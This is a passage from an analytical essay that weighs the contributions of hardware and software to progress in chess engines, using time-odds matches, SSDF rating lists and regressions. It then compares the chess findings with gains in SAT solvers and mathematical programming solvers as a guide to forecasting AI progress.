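The most striking time-odds match is one Roman Zhukov posted in the 2020 thread that Drost took part in. Fruit 2.1, a leading engine from June 2005, had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, while Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move. Both ran on one core of the same desktop processor with pondering off, and the games began from a collection of four-move openings. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11.

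The numbers in the report are consistent. The score of 70.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of 151 Elo, as Zhukov stated. Fruit used an average of 10,292 seconds per game and Stockfish 9.2, so the actual time odds were about 1,100 to 1. At nearly three hours per game, 100 games would take about 12 days if played one at a time, which fits his figure of around five days with two or three games running at once. Fruit searched 275 million nodes per move and Stockfish 187,000, a ratio of almost 1,500 to 1. With 100 games, the 95 per cent range for the lead is roughly 100 to 210 Elo, so Stockfish is very unlikely to have won by luck.

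A later retelling exaggerated the result. In October 2025, Czub (2025) questioned in the TalkChess thread *The future of computer chess* whether chess software had made any progress that hardware had not caused. Zhukov (2025) reposted his match there, and a contributor called syzygy wrote that Stockfish 15 had "crushed" Fruit. Syzygy later corrected the version to a development build from 29 April 2020, between Stockfish 11 and 12, which still had a hand-written evaluation function. The result is remarkable because of the compute ratio, but "crushed" overstates the score, since Fruit won or drew 48 of the 100 games.

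Stockfish won at time odds of 1,000 to 1, so the gain from 15 years of software was at least that large. Halving Houdini 3's compute at a similar number of nodes lowered its rating by about 150 points, so Stockfish could probably have tied the match with half as much time. The gain would then be a factor of about 2,000 in time, or 3,000 in nodes.

This is much larger than the 50-fold gain over Fritz, even though that gain covered a longer period. The Fruit match also resembles Christiano's old-computer match. Fruit played at close to tournament pace, and syzygy estimated that a single core had become less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020. But Fruit was a much stronger engine than Fritz and ran on a much faster machine. Stockfish therefore played with more nodes against Fruit than it would have needed against Fritz, and its pruning works better at higher node counts. The Stockfish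 build was also four years newer. Both results make sense if the gain from software grows with the level of play, but nobody has run the two tests under the same conditions.

Zhukov's match also supports the earlier date for Kasparov-level play on a personal computer. At three minutes per move, 187,000 nodes is about 1,000 nodes per second, the speed hippke lists for Stockfish 8 on a 386. Hippke's ladder puts Stockfish 8 at about 3000 Elo with that many nodes. Zhukov rated Fruit at over 2800 under these conditions, so his result puts the 2020 Stockfish above 2950. The two experiments roughly agree, though they used different opponents and methods. Neither ran on an actual 386, which would have had trouble fitting Zhukov's 8-megabyte hash table in memory.

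A more recent tournament matched stronger engines that were closer in age. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, Kovaci gave Houdini 6, which has a hand-written evaluation function, 100 times as much thinking time as each of 20 modern engines that use neural networks. Houdini scored 358.5 points in 720 games in 2026, almost exactly half. The extra time therefore made up for the average opponent's newer software, but it wasn't enough against Stockfish 17, which scored 23.5 points in 36 games. The factor of 100 doesn't include the compute used to train the newer engines' networks.

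### Who gets credit for ideas that needed faster computers?

Czub wasn't persuaded by matches on modern processors. He pointed to the chess computers of the early 1990s, which ran on an 8-bit processor at 5 MHz with 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Schröder's program for one of them, the Mephisto Nigel Short, reached 1950 Elo. Czub argued that if algorithms had improved, a modern programmer should be able to beat that program on the same machine.

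Christopher Whittington, another programmer from that era, made a more precise objection. Stockfish keeps large tables of what it has learned during the current search and uses them to decide which moves to examine next. This requires memory and enough speed to fill the tables with useful information. He thought most of the software's progress had depended on better hardware. Syzygy replied that he had owned a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory in 2005, far more than the 2020 Stockfish needed. That is a good answer for the comparison with Fruit, but not for a machine with 8 kilobytes of memory.

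Some modern techniques fit in very little space. Zhukov pointed to ice4, a 4,096-byte engine rated 3151 on the CCRL list. But a small program can still use a lot of working memory, and ice4 earned that rating on a modern computer.

Tuning is harder to classify. Syzygy thought one could easily beat every old engine on its own hardware by optimising the settings of the best one, and he counted that as better software. Matovic (2025) replied that such tuning requires plenty of modern hardware. Syzygy accepted that there was no evidence today's programmers would have written a stronger engine in the 1980s.

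This concession matters more for forecasting than the argument about definitions. A swap measures how well finished software runs on an old computer. It cannot show whether programmers could have written that software with only old computers to work on. Syzygy himself said that progress had depended on testing changes in large numbers of fast games. If that is right, no number of extra researchers in 1995 would have found the whole 50-fold gain over Fritz without faster machines for testing.

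Whittington proposed a test that would at least settle the question of memory. It would restrict Stockfish 11 to 64 kilobytes of memory and the speed of an 8 MHz processor, but let its developers tune it on modern computers. He said he would still bet on Stockfish under those limits.

### A checklist for a clean run

In 2021, Christiano said he would probably pay hippke $1,000 for the work already done and kept the full prize open for anyone who closed the remaining gaps. The table combines his conditions with the problems testers have since run into.

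| A clean run needs | What testers have done so far |
|---|---|
| An old engine from 2000 or earlier that was among the best of its time and gains steadily from extra compute | Fritz and Rebel are suitable, but early versions are difficult to connect to modern match programs |
| The speed of both engines on both computers, in nodes per second | Hippke collected speeds for Stockfish 8 on several old processors |
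| An old-computer match, with the handicap adjusted until the score is even | The Fritz comparison gives about 50; the Fruit match gives more than 1,000 but stopped before the score was even |
| A new-computer match, with the old engine's compute raised until the score is even | Not done for an engine from the 1990s |
| The old machine's memory for the new engine | Not done; even the 8 megabytes in the Fruit match was a choice by the tester, not the limit of a particular machine |
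| A modern engine tuned for very small searches | Not done |
| No endgame tables, opening books or pondering, and no trained network | Hippke left out the first three in his 2021 tests; choosing Stockfish 11 or earlier avoids the network |
| A third engine to check both results | Hippke used older engines to anchor his 2020 ratings, but nobody has checked the final handicaps this way |
| Hundreds of games from varied openings, with the games and scripts published | The Fruit match used varied openings but had only 100 games |

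A tester could estimate the result of the new-computer match, the largest gap in the evidence, without playing three-week games. Rebel could play copies of itself with twice the time, as in the Houdini ladder, until measuring the gains took too much computing time. Matches against engines of intermediate strength, such as Fruit and Houdini, could link its rating to Stockfish's. The tester would still have to extrapolate the last few doublings, and for an engine that gains less and less from each one, a small error in the extrapolated curve could change the estimated compute ratio by a factor of ten or more.

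## Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

A handicap match gives a compute ratio, but people often want to know what percentage of the progress in chess came from faster computers and what percentage came from better programs. Calculating this requires four ratings, one for each pairing of an old or new engine with an old or new computer.

The Swedish rating list contains many such sets, because the association tested some engines on more than one computer. *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) rates 391 combinations of engine and computer on a single scale, using 153,481 games. Here are four of the ratings.

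| | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | Gain from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz 8 (older) | 2781 | 2900 | 119 |
| Deep Rybka 3 (newer) | 3072 | 3194 | 122 |
| Gain from the engine | 291 | 294 | |

Replacing both the engine and the computer adds 413 points. If the computer changes first, it contributes 119 of them, or 29 per cent. If the engine changes first, the computer contributes 122, or 30 per cent. Each rating has a margin of error of 20 to 36 points, so the close agreement is partly luck. Deep Rybka 3 also ran as a 64-bit program on the newer machine, and the computer's share includes any speed gained from that.

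The same ratings help explain the jump of 2008, when a faster computer and a new version of Rybka joined the list together. The previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1, is rated 2923 on the Athlon, and Deep Rybka 3 is rated 271 points higher on the Q6600. Deep Rybka 3 reaches 3072 on the Athlon, so the new engine accounts for 149 of those points and the new computer for the other 122. The 122 points are close to a figure AI Impacts quotes from the time, an average gain of 120 points for programs on the list.

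### When the order matters

The order makes a bigger difference when each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. Take Laskos's results for Houdini 3, and imagine a new engine that gets as much from one node as Houdini gets from 16. Suppose the new computer is eight times as fast as the old one. Adding up the gains on Laskos's ladder gives these ratings, relative to the old engine on the old computer:

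| | Old computer (128,000 nodes per move) | New computer (1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 0 | 385 |
| New engine | 478 | 703 |

The faster computer accounts for 385 of the 703 points (55 per cent) if it is counted first, but only 225 (32 per cent) if it is counted second. Whichever improvement is counted first gets more of the credit because the curve is steeper at the start.

Counting in doublings of compute removes this problem. The computer supplies three doublings and the engine four, so the computer's share is 43 per cent in either order. But this works only because the imaginary engine is 16 times as efficient at every level of play. With real software, the efficiency gain varies with the level. In the comparison with Fritz, software supplied at most 36 per cent of the doublings at the 1995 standard and far more at the 2015 standard.

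### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke measured the percentage split between compute and algorithms using two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. He chose a good desktop processor from each period for under about $1,000: an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 and an AMD 5950X for 2021. Using all cores, Stockfish searches 10 million nodes per second on the Intel and 78 million on the AMD, which is about eight times as fast.

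He then played Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 with different amounts of time. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much time to play as well as Stockfish 13. With eight times as much time, it gained 189 points.

To estimate compute's share of progress, hippke divided those 189 points by the rating gap between the versions. The result was 50 per cent using the CCRL list's gap of 379 points, and 30 per cent using the 631-point gap from the developers' own tests, where self-play exaggerates differences. He concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of progress and algorithms the rest.

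There is a problem with the figure he divided by. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of an i7-4770K (Banks, 2020, *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*). The developers also test versions on equal terms, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes a set of 40,000-game tests with the same time limit for both sides. If both gaps come from equal hardware, they measure the gain from software alone, and the gain from hardware has to be added to get total progress.

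| | CCRL gap (379) | Developers' gap (631) |
|---|---|---|
| 189 as a share of the gap | 50% | 30% |
| 189 as a share of the gap plus 189 | 33% | 23% |

Hippke did not make the calculation in the bottom row. It assumes that Stockfish 13 would also gain 189 points from a computer eight times as fast, but the engine would probably gain less. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish on one processor at several time limits, each with a small increment per move. Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 8 by 331 points with 8 seconds per side, 255 with 60 seconds and 231 with 144 seconds. The older version therefore gained 76 points more than the newer one when the time limit rose from 8 seconds to 60. In the forum thread *What was Stockfish 13 rating*, Uri Blass quotes CCRL ratings for Stockfish 13 of 3493 on one processor and 3526 on four, a gain of only 33 points.

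Suppose Stockfish 13 gains 113 points from the faster computer, 76 fewer than Stockfish 3 does. Total progress on the CCRL scale would then be 492 points. Compute would account for 38 per cent of it if counted before algorithms and 23 per cent if counted after.

The calculation is simpler in doublings. The computer accounts for three doublings and the software for five (32 is two to the fifth power), so compute's share is three eighths, or 37.5 per cent. This figure is better because both numbers come from the same experiment and neither depends on a rating list.

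The doublings also suggest that both rating gaps are too large for hippke's conditions. Stockfish 3 gained an average of 63 points from each of the first three doublings. At that rate, the five doublings it needed to catch up would add 315 points. Later doublings usually add less, so the true gap in his games was probably no more than 315 points.

His estimate of 32 is less certain than his range of 30 to 35 implies. He recommends at least 100 games per match, but if half of them are draws, a tied match of 100 games still has a margin of error of about 48 points. At 63 points per doubling, the handicap could be anywhere from about 19 to 54. Across that range, compute's share in doublings would only vary between 34 and 41 per cent. Pooling several matches would narrow the range.

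Hippke also slowed Stockfish 13 down. It tied with Stockfish 3 when it had 375,000 nodes per move against Stockfish 3's 10 million, a 27-fold handicap, which he rounds to 30. This is encouragingly close to 32, but it is based on only ten games.

His main tests all used very fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and he assumed the result would hold in longer ones. He also represented the newer processor's speed by giving the old engine eight times as much time, but part of that speed comes from extra cores, which help an engine less than extra time does. Stockfish 13 also already contains a neural network, and the 32-fold gain doesn't include the compute used to train it.

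### Rebel 6 on a modern computer

After Rebel 6 lost 1,000 straight games to Stockfish 14, Hippke eventually got a usable result by testing it against Stockfish 13. He rented a server and ran 18 games at a time. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and won none, which put it 941 points behind, with a margin of error of 63.

He took 3630 as Stockfish's rating, which put Rebel at 2689 on the modern server, 274 points above its rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points, so he credited compute with 23 per cent of the improvement. He concluded that compute's share was about 50 per cent over ten years and 22 per cent over 25, and attributed the difference to diminishing returns.

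The two percentages aren't comparable because hippke divided by total progress for Rebel but by the gain from software alone for Stockfish 3. Dividing by total progress in both cases gives 33 per cent (with the CCRL gap) and 23 per cent.

Rebel's old rating also needs correcting. Hippke took 2415 from a list published in December 1996. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered all its computer ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top ones looked too high compared with human ratings. On the July 2020 list, Rebel 6 is rated 2308 on the same Pentium. From that starting point, the modern computer accounts for 381 of the 1,322 points gained, or 29 per cent. The match's margin of error gives a range of 24 to 34 per cent, and there is further uncertainty because Stockfish's 3630 isn't on the Swedish scale. After these corrections, most of the supposed fall from 50 to 22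 per cent disappears.

Hippke wondered why 200 times as much compute had added so few points. Diminishing returns may be part of the answer, but the true ratio was probably much smaller than 200. He assumed that Rebel searched 90,000 nodes per move on the Pentium. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* states that the Swedish association allows two hours for the first 40 moves. That averages three minutes per move, so Rebel would have searched only 500 nodes per second. By hippke's own figures, Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 nodes per second on a slower Pentium. His number for the server also looks wrong. At 1.5 million nodes per second and 2.1 seconds per move, an engine searches about 3 million nodes per move, not the 17.5 million he gives.

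A separate test avoids this problem by measuring the handicap directly. Rebel with 16 million nodes per move played about as well as Stockfish 13 with 20,000, so the newer software was 800 times as efficient at that level of play.

### Adding up the changes of computer

Rebel's gain on a modern server is an odd measure of hardware progress, because its author never designed it for so much compute. An alternative is to measure the gain from each change of computer, using engines that the association tested on both machines, and then add the gains together. Economists measure long-run inflation in a similar way, by comparing prices over short periods and linking the results. The July 2020 list has enough engines tested on more than one machine to use this method from the 486 processors of the early 1990s onwards.

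| Change of computer | Engines compared | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 486 (50–66 MHz) → Pentium (90 MHz) | 8 | 69 |
| → Pentium MMX (200 MHz) | 5 | 79 |
| → K6-2 (450 MHz) | 5 | 69 |
| → Athlon (1.2 GHz) | 13 | 90 |
| → Q6600 (2.4 GHz) | 6 | 116 |
| → Ryzen 1800X (3.6 GHz) | 12 | 45 |
| Total | | 468 |

The best engine on the 486 is Genius 4, at 2269, and the best on the Ryzen is Stockfish 11, at 3558. Hardware accounts for 468 of the 1,289 points between them, or 36 per cent, and software accounts for the other 64 per cent. Sandin and Haworth published the ratings but did not calculate this split.

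Engines vary a lot in how much they gain from faster hardware. Chess Tiger 15 gained 49 points when moved from the K6-2 to the Athlon, while Gandalf 4.32h gained 135. Gains from the Q6600 to the Ryzen ranged from 16 points for Stockfish 8 to 88 for Wasp 2.01. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01*, a later list, reports a gain of 73 points for Booot 6.5. The averages should be reasonably reliable, but a share calculated from one pair of engines could be far off.

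The association's choices also affect the result. Its games are slow, which reduces the gain from a faster computer. It changes computers only occasionally, so its machines fall behind what players can buy. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) still used the Ryzen, and a forum member replied that a newer processor was about four times as fast. Using a newer computer for the last step would raise the hardware share slightly.

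The ratings should also all come from one edition of the list. Besides the 100-point cut in 2000, the association lowered the list by about 70 points in 1989 and by smaller amounts in several other years. A series built from each year's published ratings would therefore understate how much engines have improved.

### A regression across sixty years

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a very different percentage without playing any games. They collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program ran on an IBM mainframe, to 2019. Until 2006 the ratings come from games against humans, and after that from the world computer championship. For 31 programs with both figures, they fitted a straight line:

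Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions searched per second)

A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. This is close to the programmers' rule of 70 points per doubling, and to the 200 points per tenfold increase in speed that the Deep Blue team had expected. The fitted line accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute that share to computing power and the remaining 12 per cent to everything else, including algorithmic improvements that were independent of computing power.

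They did the same for four other fields:

| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Weather forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 18–22 | error falls by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration at BP | 33 | drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

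The second main finding of Thompson and colleagues is that steady gains require exponential growth in compute. If ten times the compute takes a third of a degree off the error in a weather forecast, taking off another third of a degree requires a hundred times the original amount. Fields could afford this growth because computing became much cheaper, so progress of this kind would slow down if prices stopped falling.

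They contrast this pattern with standard economic models, in which output rises as a power of each input. For chess, the contrast depends on the scale, because Elo is already logarithmic. A gain of 242 points multiplies the ratio between two players' expected scores by about four. Measured by that ratio, performance rises as roughly the 0.6th power of compute, which is the sort of relationship economists assume. The weather result is harder to reinterpret, because forecasters measure their errors in degrees.

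### What the regression can't separate

The theory behind the regression is a production function, an equation economists use to relate output to inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Here Y is performance, L is labour, K is ordinary capital and IT is computing power. The exponents determine how much each input matters. A covers productivity, including better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues argue that labour and ordinary capital changed too little to matter much. They don't claim this about A, but they have no measure of it, so the regression includes only computing power.

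This is a serious problem when algorithms and compute improve together. In their data, computing power grew by 38 per cent a year, or 0.14 on the log10 scale. If ten times the compute added only 100 points, and better software added 20 points every year, compute would contribute 14 points a year and total progress would be 34. A regression on compute alone would divide 34 by 0.14 and find 243 points for each tenfold increase. It would explain all of the variation even though compute caused only 41 per cent of the progress, and it would produce the same line if compute had caused all of it.

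The Swedish list shows that this is a practical concern. Over the period it covers, keeping the engine fixed gives computers about a third of the credit. The 88 per cent figure covers a longer period and measures how closely ratings and computing power moved together, which is different from computers' share of the credit.

Positions per second also depends partly on software. A programmer who makes an engine's code twice as fast doubles the number of positions it searches per second on the same machine, and the regression counts that as extra computing power.

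Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading on two grounds. Engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that more compute improves results, and organisations spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers because they believed it. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical improvement compute produced. In their conclusion they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", which is a more defensible claim. It counts software adapted to bigger computers as part of compute's contribution, whereas Christiano wanted to count that software separately.

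They also tested whether the relationship was an artefact of two rising trends, by comparing changes in ratings with changes in computing power. For chess, the estimated gain from ten times the compute fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and compute explained 3 per cent of the variation in the changes. The chess result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although they describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field. The relationship was stronger in Go, where the gain was 209 points and compute explained 24 per cent of the variation. Changes are noisier than levels, and programmers may need time to make use of a new machine, so 93 could be too low. Still, most of the evidence in the original chess regression comes from the shared trend.

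Even the percentage of variation explained depends on the scale. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the rating instead of the rating, the figure for chess fell from 88 to 80 per cent and the figure for Go rose from 49 to 63 per cent.

### A share that changes by itself

With a straight line like Thompson's, compute that grows by a fixed percentage adds the same number of points every year. The self-play results flatten faster than that. In the discussion below *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke fitted them with a double logarithm. A simple model combines a curve of this kind with steady progress in software:

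Elo = a × ln(ln C) + b × t

C is compute, t is time and b is the number of points software adds per unit of time. If compute grows exponentially, the unit of time can be chosen so that C = e^t. Then ln C is simply t, and

Elo = a × ln t + b × t

At any moment, compute adds a/t per unit of time and software adds b. Compute's share of current progress is therefore a / (a + bt). With a and b both set to 1, it develops like this:

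| Time (t) | Current gain from compute | Current gain from software | Compute's share now | Compute's share since t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 25% | 35% |
| 9 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 10% | 22% |

In this model, compute's share of the credit falls from a half to a tenth, even though compute grows at a constant rate and programmers get no better at improving software. Its average share since the start falls more slowly, so the average always overstates compute's current contribution. The model oversimplifies by assuming that every engine gains equally from extra compute, when newer versions of Stockfish gain less than older ones.

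The Swedish list does show computers contributing a falling share of progress. Ratings rose by 654 points from Genius 4 on the 486 to Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon, and changes of computer account for 307 of those points, or 47 per cent. They rose by another 635 points from there to Stockfish 11 on the Ryzen, and changes of computer account for 161 of those, or 25 per cent. The share may have fallen because of diminishing returns, or because the association's computers improved more slowly in the later period, and the list doesn't record how many nodes per second each engine searched. Either way, a forecaster in 2008 who assumed that the earlier share would hold would have overestimated the computers' share of the next 12 years' progress by a factor of almost two.

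## Checking whether chess is typical of search-based programs

Chess engines are one of many kinds of programs that search a tree of possibilities and skip the branches that can't affect the answer. If hardware and software contributed to progress in similar proportions across these programs, the chess results would be relevant beyond chess. Researchers have now compared the two contributions for several other programs of this kind.

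### Grace's survey of six fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered existing records of progress in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning, without running new experiments. For chess she used three rating lists (CCRL, the Swedish list and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament) and estimates going back to the 1960s. She found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades.

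To judge how much of this progress came from hardware, Grace looked for estimates of how much extra speed improved ratings. According to forum folklore, doubling a processor's speed added 60 points and doubling the number of processors added 40. If speed doubled every two years, faster processors would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Grace called the evidence very noisy but consistent with hardware causing about half of all progress. The 2020 Swedish ratings, which allow the same engine to be compared on different hardware, put hardware's share closer to a third.

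Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being one extra piece that the weaker player places on the board at the start. Doubling a program's compute added around 100 Elo points in the middle of its range and less higher up. Grace again thought hardware could explain about half of the improvement. This is weaker evidence than the chess result, because many of the programs were rated on a public server where their owners could use any computer. Progress was also less steady. In a yearly challenge against young human players, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others.

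Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of total progress. Only some of the six fields support this estimate. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but people also spent far more computing time on the later records, and she couldn't separate the causes. The physics figures came from a report arguing for more spending on simulations. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

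### Old SAT solvers on new computers

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true. The formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. Suppose the clauses are "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B or C". The first two can both hold only if B is true, and the third then requires C to be true, so the formula is true when B and C are both true. Adding the clause "not C" would leave no solution. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many to try one by one.

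Solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value for one variable, worked out which other values followed, and went back when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, programmers began writing solvers that also identify the guesses that caused the contradiction and add a clause ruling that combination out, so they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere in the tree. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, made solvers so much faster that researchers speak of a revolution.

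In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) swapped old and new software and hardware, as Christiano later wanted done for chess. They ran three old and three new solvers on 200 problems, using both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per problem.

| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
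|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **At least one old solver** | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **At least one new solver** | **124** | **198** |

Together, the new solvers solved 124 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers solved the same number on the new computer. Individually, the new solvers did slightly better, averaging 94 problems to the old solvers' 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

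The order of the two improvements matters here too, but in the opposite direction from chess. Starting from 87 solved problems, either improvement alone adds 37 and the other then adds 74, so whichever comes second accounts for two thirds of the total gain. This may reflect the collection of problems more than the solvers. Its compilers sampled problems along a bell curve of difficulty, so an improvement adds more problems in the middle of the range than one of the same size does at the easy end. For the same reason, we cannot convert these counts into a compute ratio like the 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13.

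Solvers also show signs of adaptation to modern machines. MapleSat won the 2019 solver competition and was the best of the six on the new computer, but on the old one it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that MapleSat's data structures and tuning suited modern hardware.

The tie also depends on the starting date. Grasp already had clause learning in 1996, so both teams came after the biggest breakthrough in the field. Fichte and colleagues left out earlier types of solver, the best of which solved fewer than 20 problems even on the 2019 computer. They did test solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to illustrate each period. With these, the comparison favored software or hardware depending on whether a program simplified the formulas first. Without that step, Knuth's clause-learning solver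 solved 31 problems on the old computer, while his solver of the older type solved 4 on the new one. With it, the older type solved 45 on the new computer, and the clause-learning solver still solved only 31 on the old one.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the machines and materials it has. In the mixed-integer version, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses a company opens. A solver begins by ignoring that rule. If the best answer is 2.5 warehouses, it splits the problem into one case with at most two and another with at least three, and keeps splitting cases in the same way. It drops a case when the best possible result there is worse than a solution it has already found, much as alpha-beta pruning drops a chess move.

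Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured hardware and software progress separately. For hardware, they ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. For software, they ran the leading commercial solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the modern processor and kept the best time from each period for each problem. The newer software was about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying these by the hardware gain gives combined speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000.

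The software figures probably include some hardware progress. The new solvers could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so any gain from the extra cores counts as software progress. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers had also tuned the newer solvers on the public test problems.

Counting in doublings puts these results on the same footing as the chess experiments.

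| Comparison | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Software's share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1995 to 2015, at the 1995 standard | 50 | over 1,000 | at most 36% |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 | 32 | 8 | 63% |
| Linear programming, 2001 to 2020 | 9 | 20 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001 to 2020 | 50 | 20 | 57% |

The two chess results are further apart than the two from optimisation, so chess doesn't look unusual on this measure. Part of the spread comes from different definitions of hardware progress. The first row measures the fall in the cost of compute, while the optimisation rows compare particular processors, mainly using one core. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes algorithmic progress in such studies as "on par with" hardware progress, which is fair as a rough average.

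The next comparison of this kind will be harder. In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, the chips also used to train neural networks. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a linear programming solver written for these chips. It solved 382 of 383 test problems to moderate accuracy. Solvers like this have no Pentium III version, so a tester couldn't simply run one on the old machine.

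### When the old solver never finishes

The 50-fold gain covers only problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the most recent test collection, even with a modern computer and a full day for each. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149.

Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have taken on the 149. It could have been two days or a million years, and an average speed-up needs a number. Testers often put in the time limit itself, or multiply it by 10 or 100 as a penalty for failing. Koch and colleagues calculated what each choice would do to the average for the whole collection:

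| Time counted for an unsolved problem | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

Every cell of the table uses the same solvers, problems and computer. Because the tester can get almost any answer by changing the rules, Koch and colleagues reported two results separately. The new generation of solvers was 50 times as fast on problems that both generations could solve, and 62 per cent of the collection could be solved only by the new one. Rebel 6's 1,000 straight defeats presented the same difficulty in chess.

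This probably explains why published figures for these solvers differ so much. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, which found an average speed-up of 68 times. Grace used a series of gains between successive versions over the same period and found that speed had roughly doubled every year, which compounds to about 65,000 times over the 16 years. In the direct comparison, the 1991 version solved only 15 per cent of the problems before the time limit, so the limit hid most of the speed-up. Comparing successive versions hides much less of it, because the gap at each step is small. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which gives a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, also warns that a time limit makes the older solvers look better than they are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens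 of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still gives a wide range for the total speed-up since the early 2000s, including hardware, from a thousandfold to a millionfold.

The relative contributions of hardware and software also change over the life of a single problem. According to Koch and colleagues, when an unsolvable problem becomes solvable, the reason is almost always better algorithms. After that, both hardware and software make the problem easier, and once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. For example, no solver could solve one linear problem with 29 million variables when researchers published it in 2008. A year later, CPLEX solved it in 139 days. About a decade after that, newer software on a much larger computer solved it in 16.5 hours. That is a speed-up of about 200, but the first year's progress can't be expressed as a finite speed-up because there was no earlier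 solution time to compare with.

Even with more compute, the old solvers would have solved few of these problems. Only 14 of the test problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a twelvefold increase in time helped little. Similarly, the last doublings of compute add little to a chess engine's strength.

### Does a smooth record mean there were no breakthroughs?

The reader who raised the selection objection to *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought that a field keeps a long, smooth record only if no single idea transforms it. They also pictured a range from fields where nearly all progress comes from software to fields where nearly all of it comes from hardware. Before using chess to predict progress in AI, a forecaster would have to explain why AI should fall at the same point on that range as chess.

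Christiano asked whether the reader expected chess to be unrelated even to SAT solving or factoring. He agreed that board games attract early work because it is obvious how to begin, and thought the same was true of SAT solving and factoring. He argued that chess was worth studying because a forecaster who has looked at several fields will usually judge a new one better than someone who has looked at none.

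The fields do agree on software's share of the progress, which is between roughly a third and two thirds in each comparison. The tie in SAT solving is consistent with this. A forecaster who knew only the chess results would have made a decent guess about the other fields.

But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers chose all these fields partly for their standard tests and long records, so the original selection problem applies to every one of them. Grace herself warned that mixed-integer programming had come to people's attention because it had improved so much. Most of the programs also use similar methods. Chess engines, SAT solvers and mixed-integer solvers all search trees and gain from better pruning, so their agreement is better evidence about search than about software in general. Linear programming solvers are an exception, since they don't search a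 tree, and Koch and colleagues attribute their gains to things like faster linear algebra and better preprocessing. Grace also quotes a claim that between 1970 and 1995 algorithms made simulations of magnetic materials ten million times faster, while computers made them a thousand times faster. The source was again the report promoting simulations, but if the figure is even roughly right, software can improve much faster than hardware.

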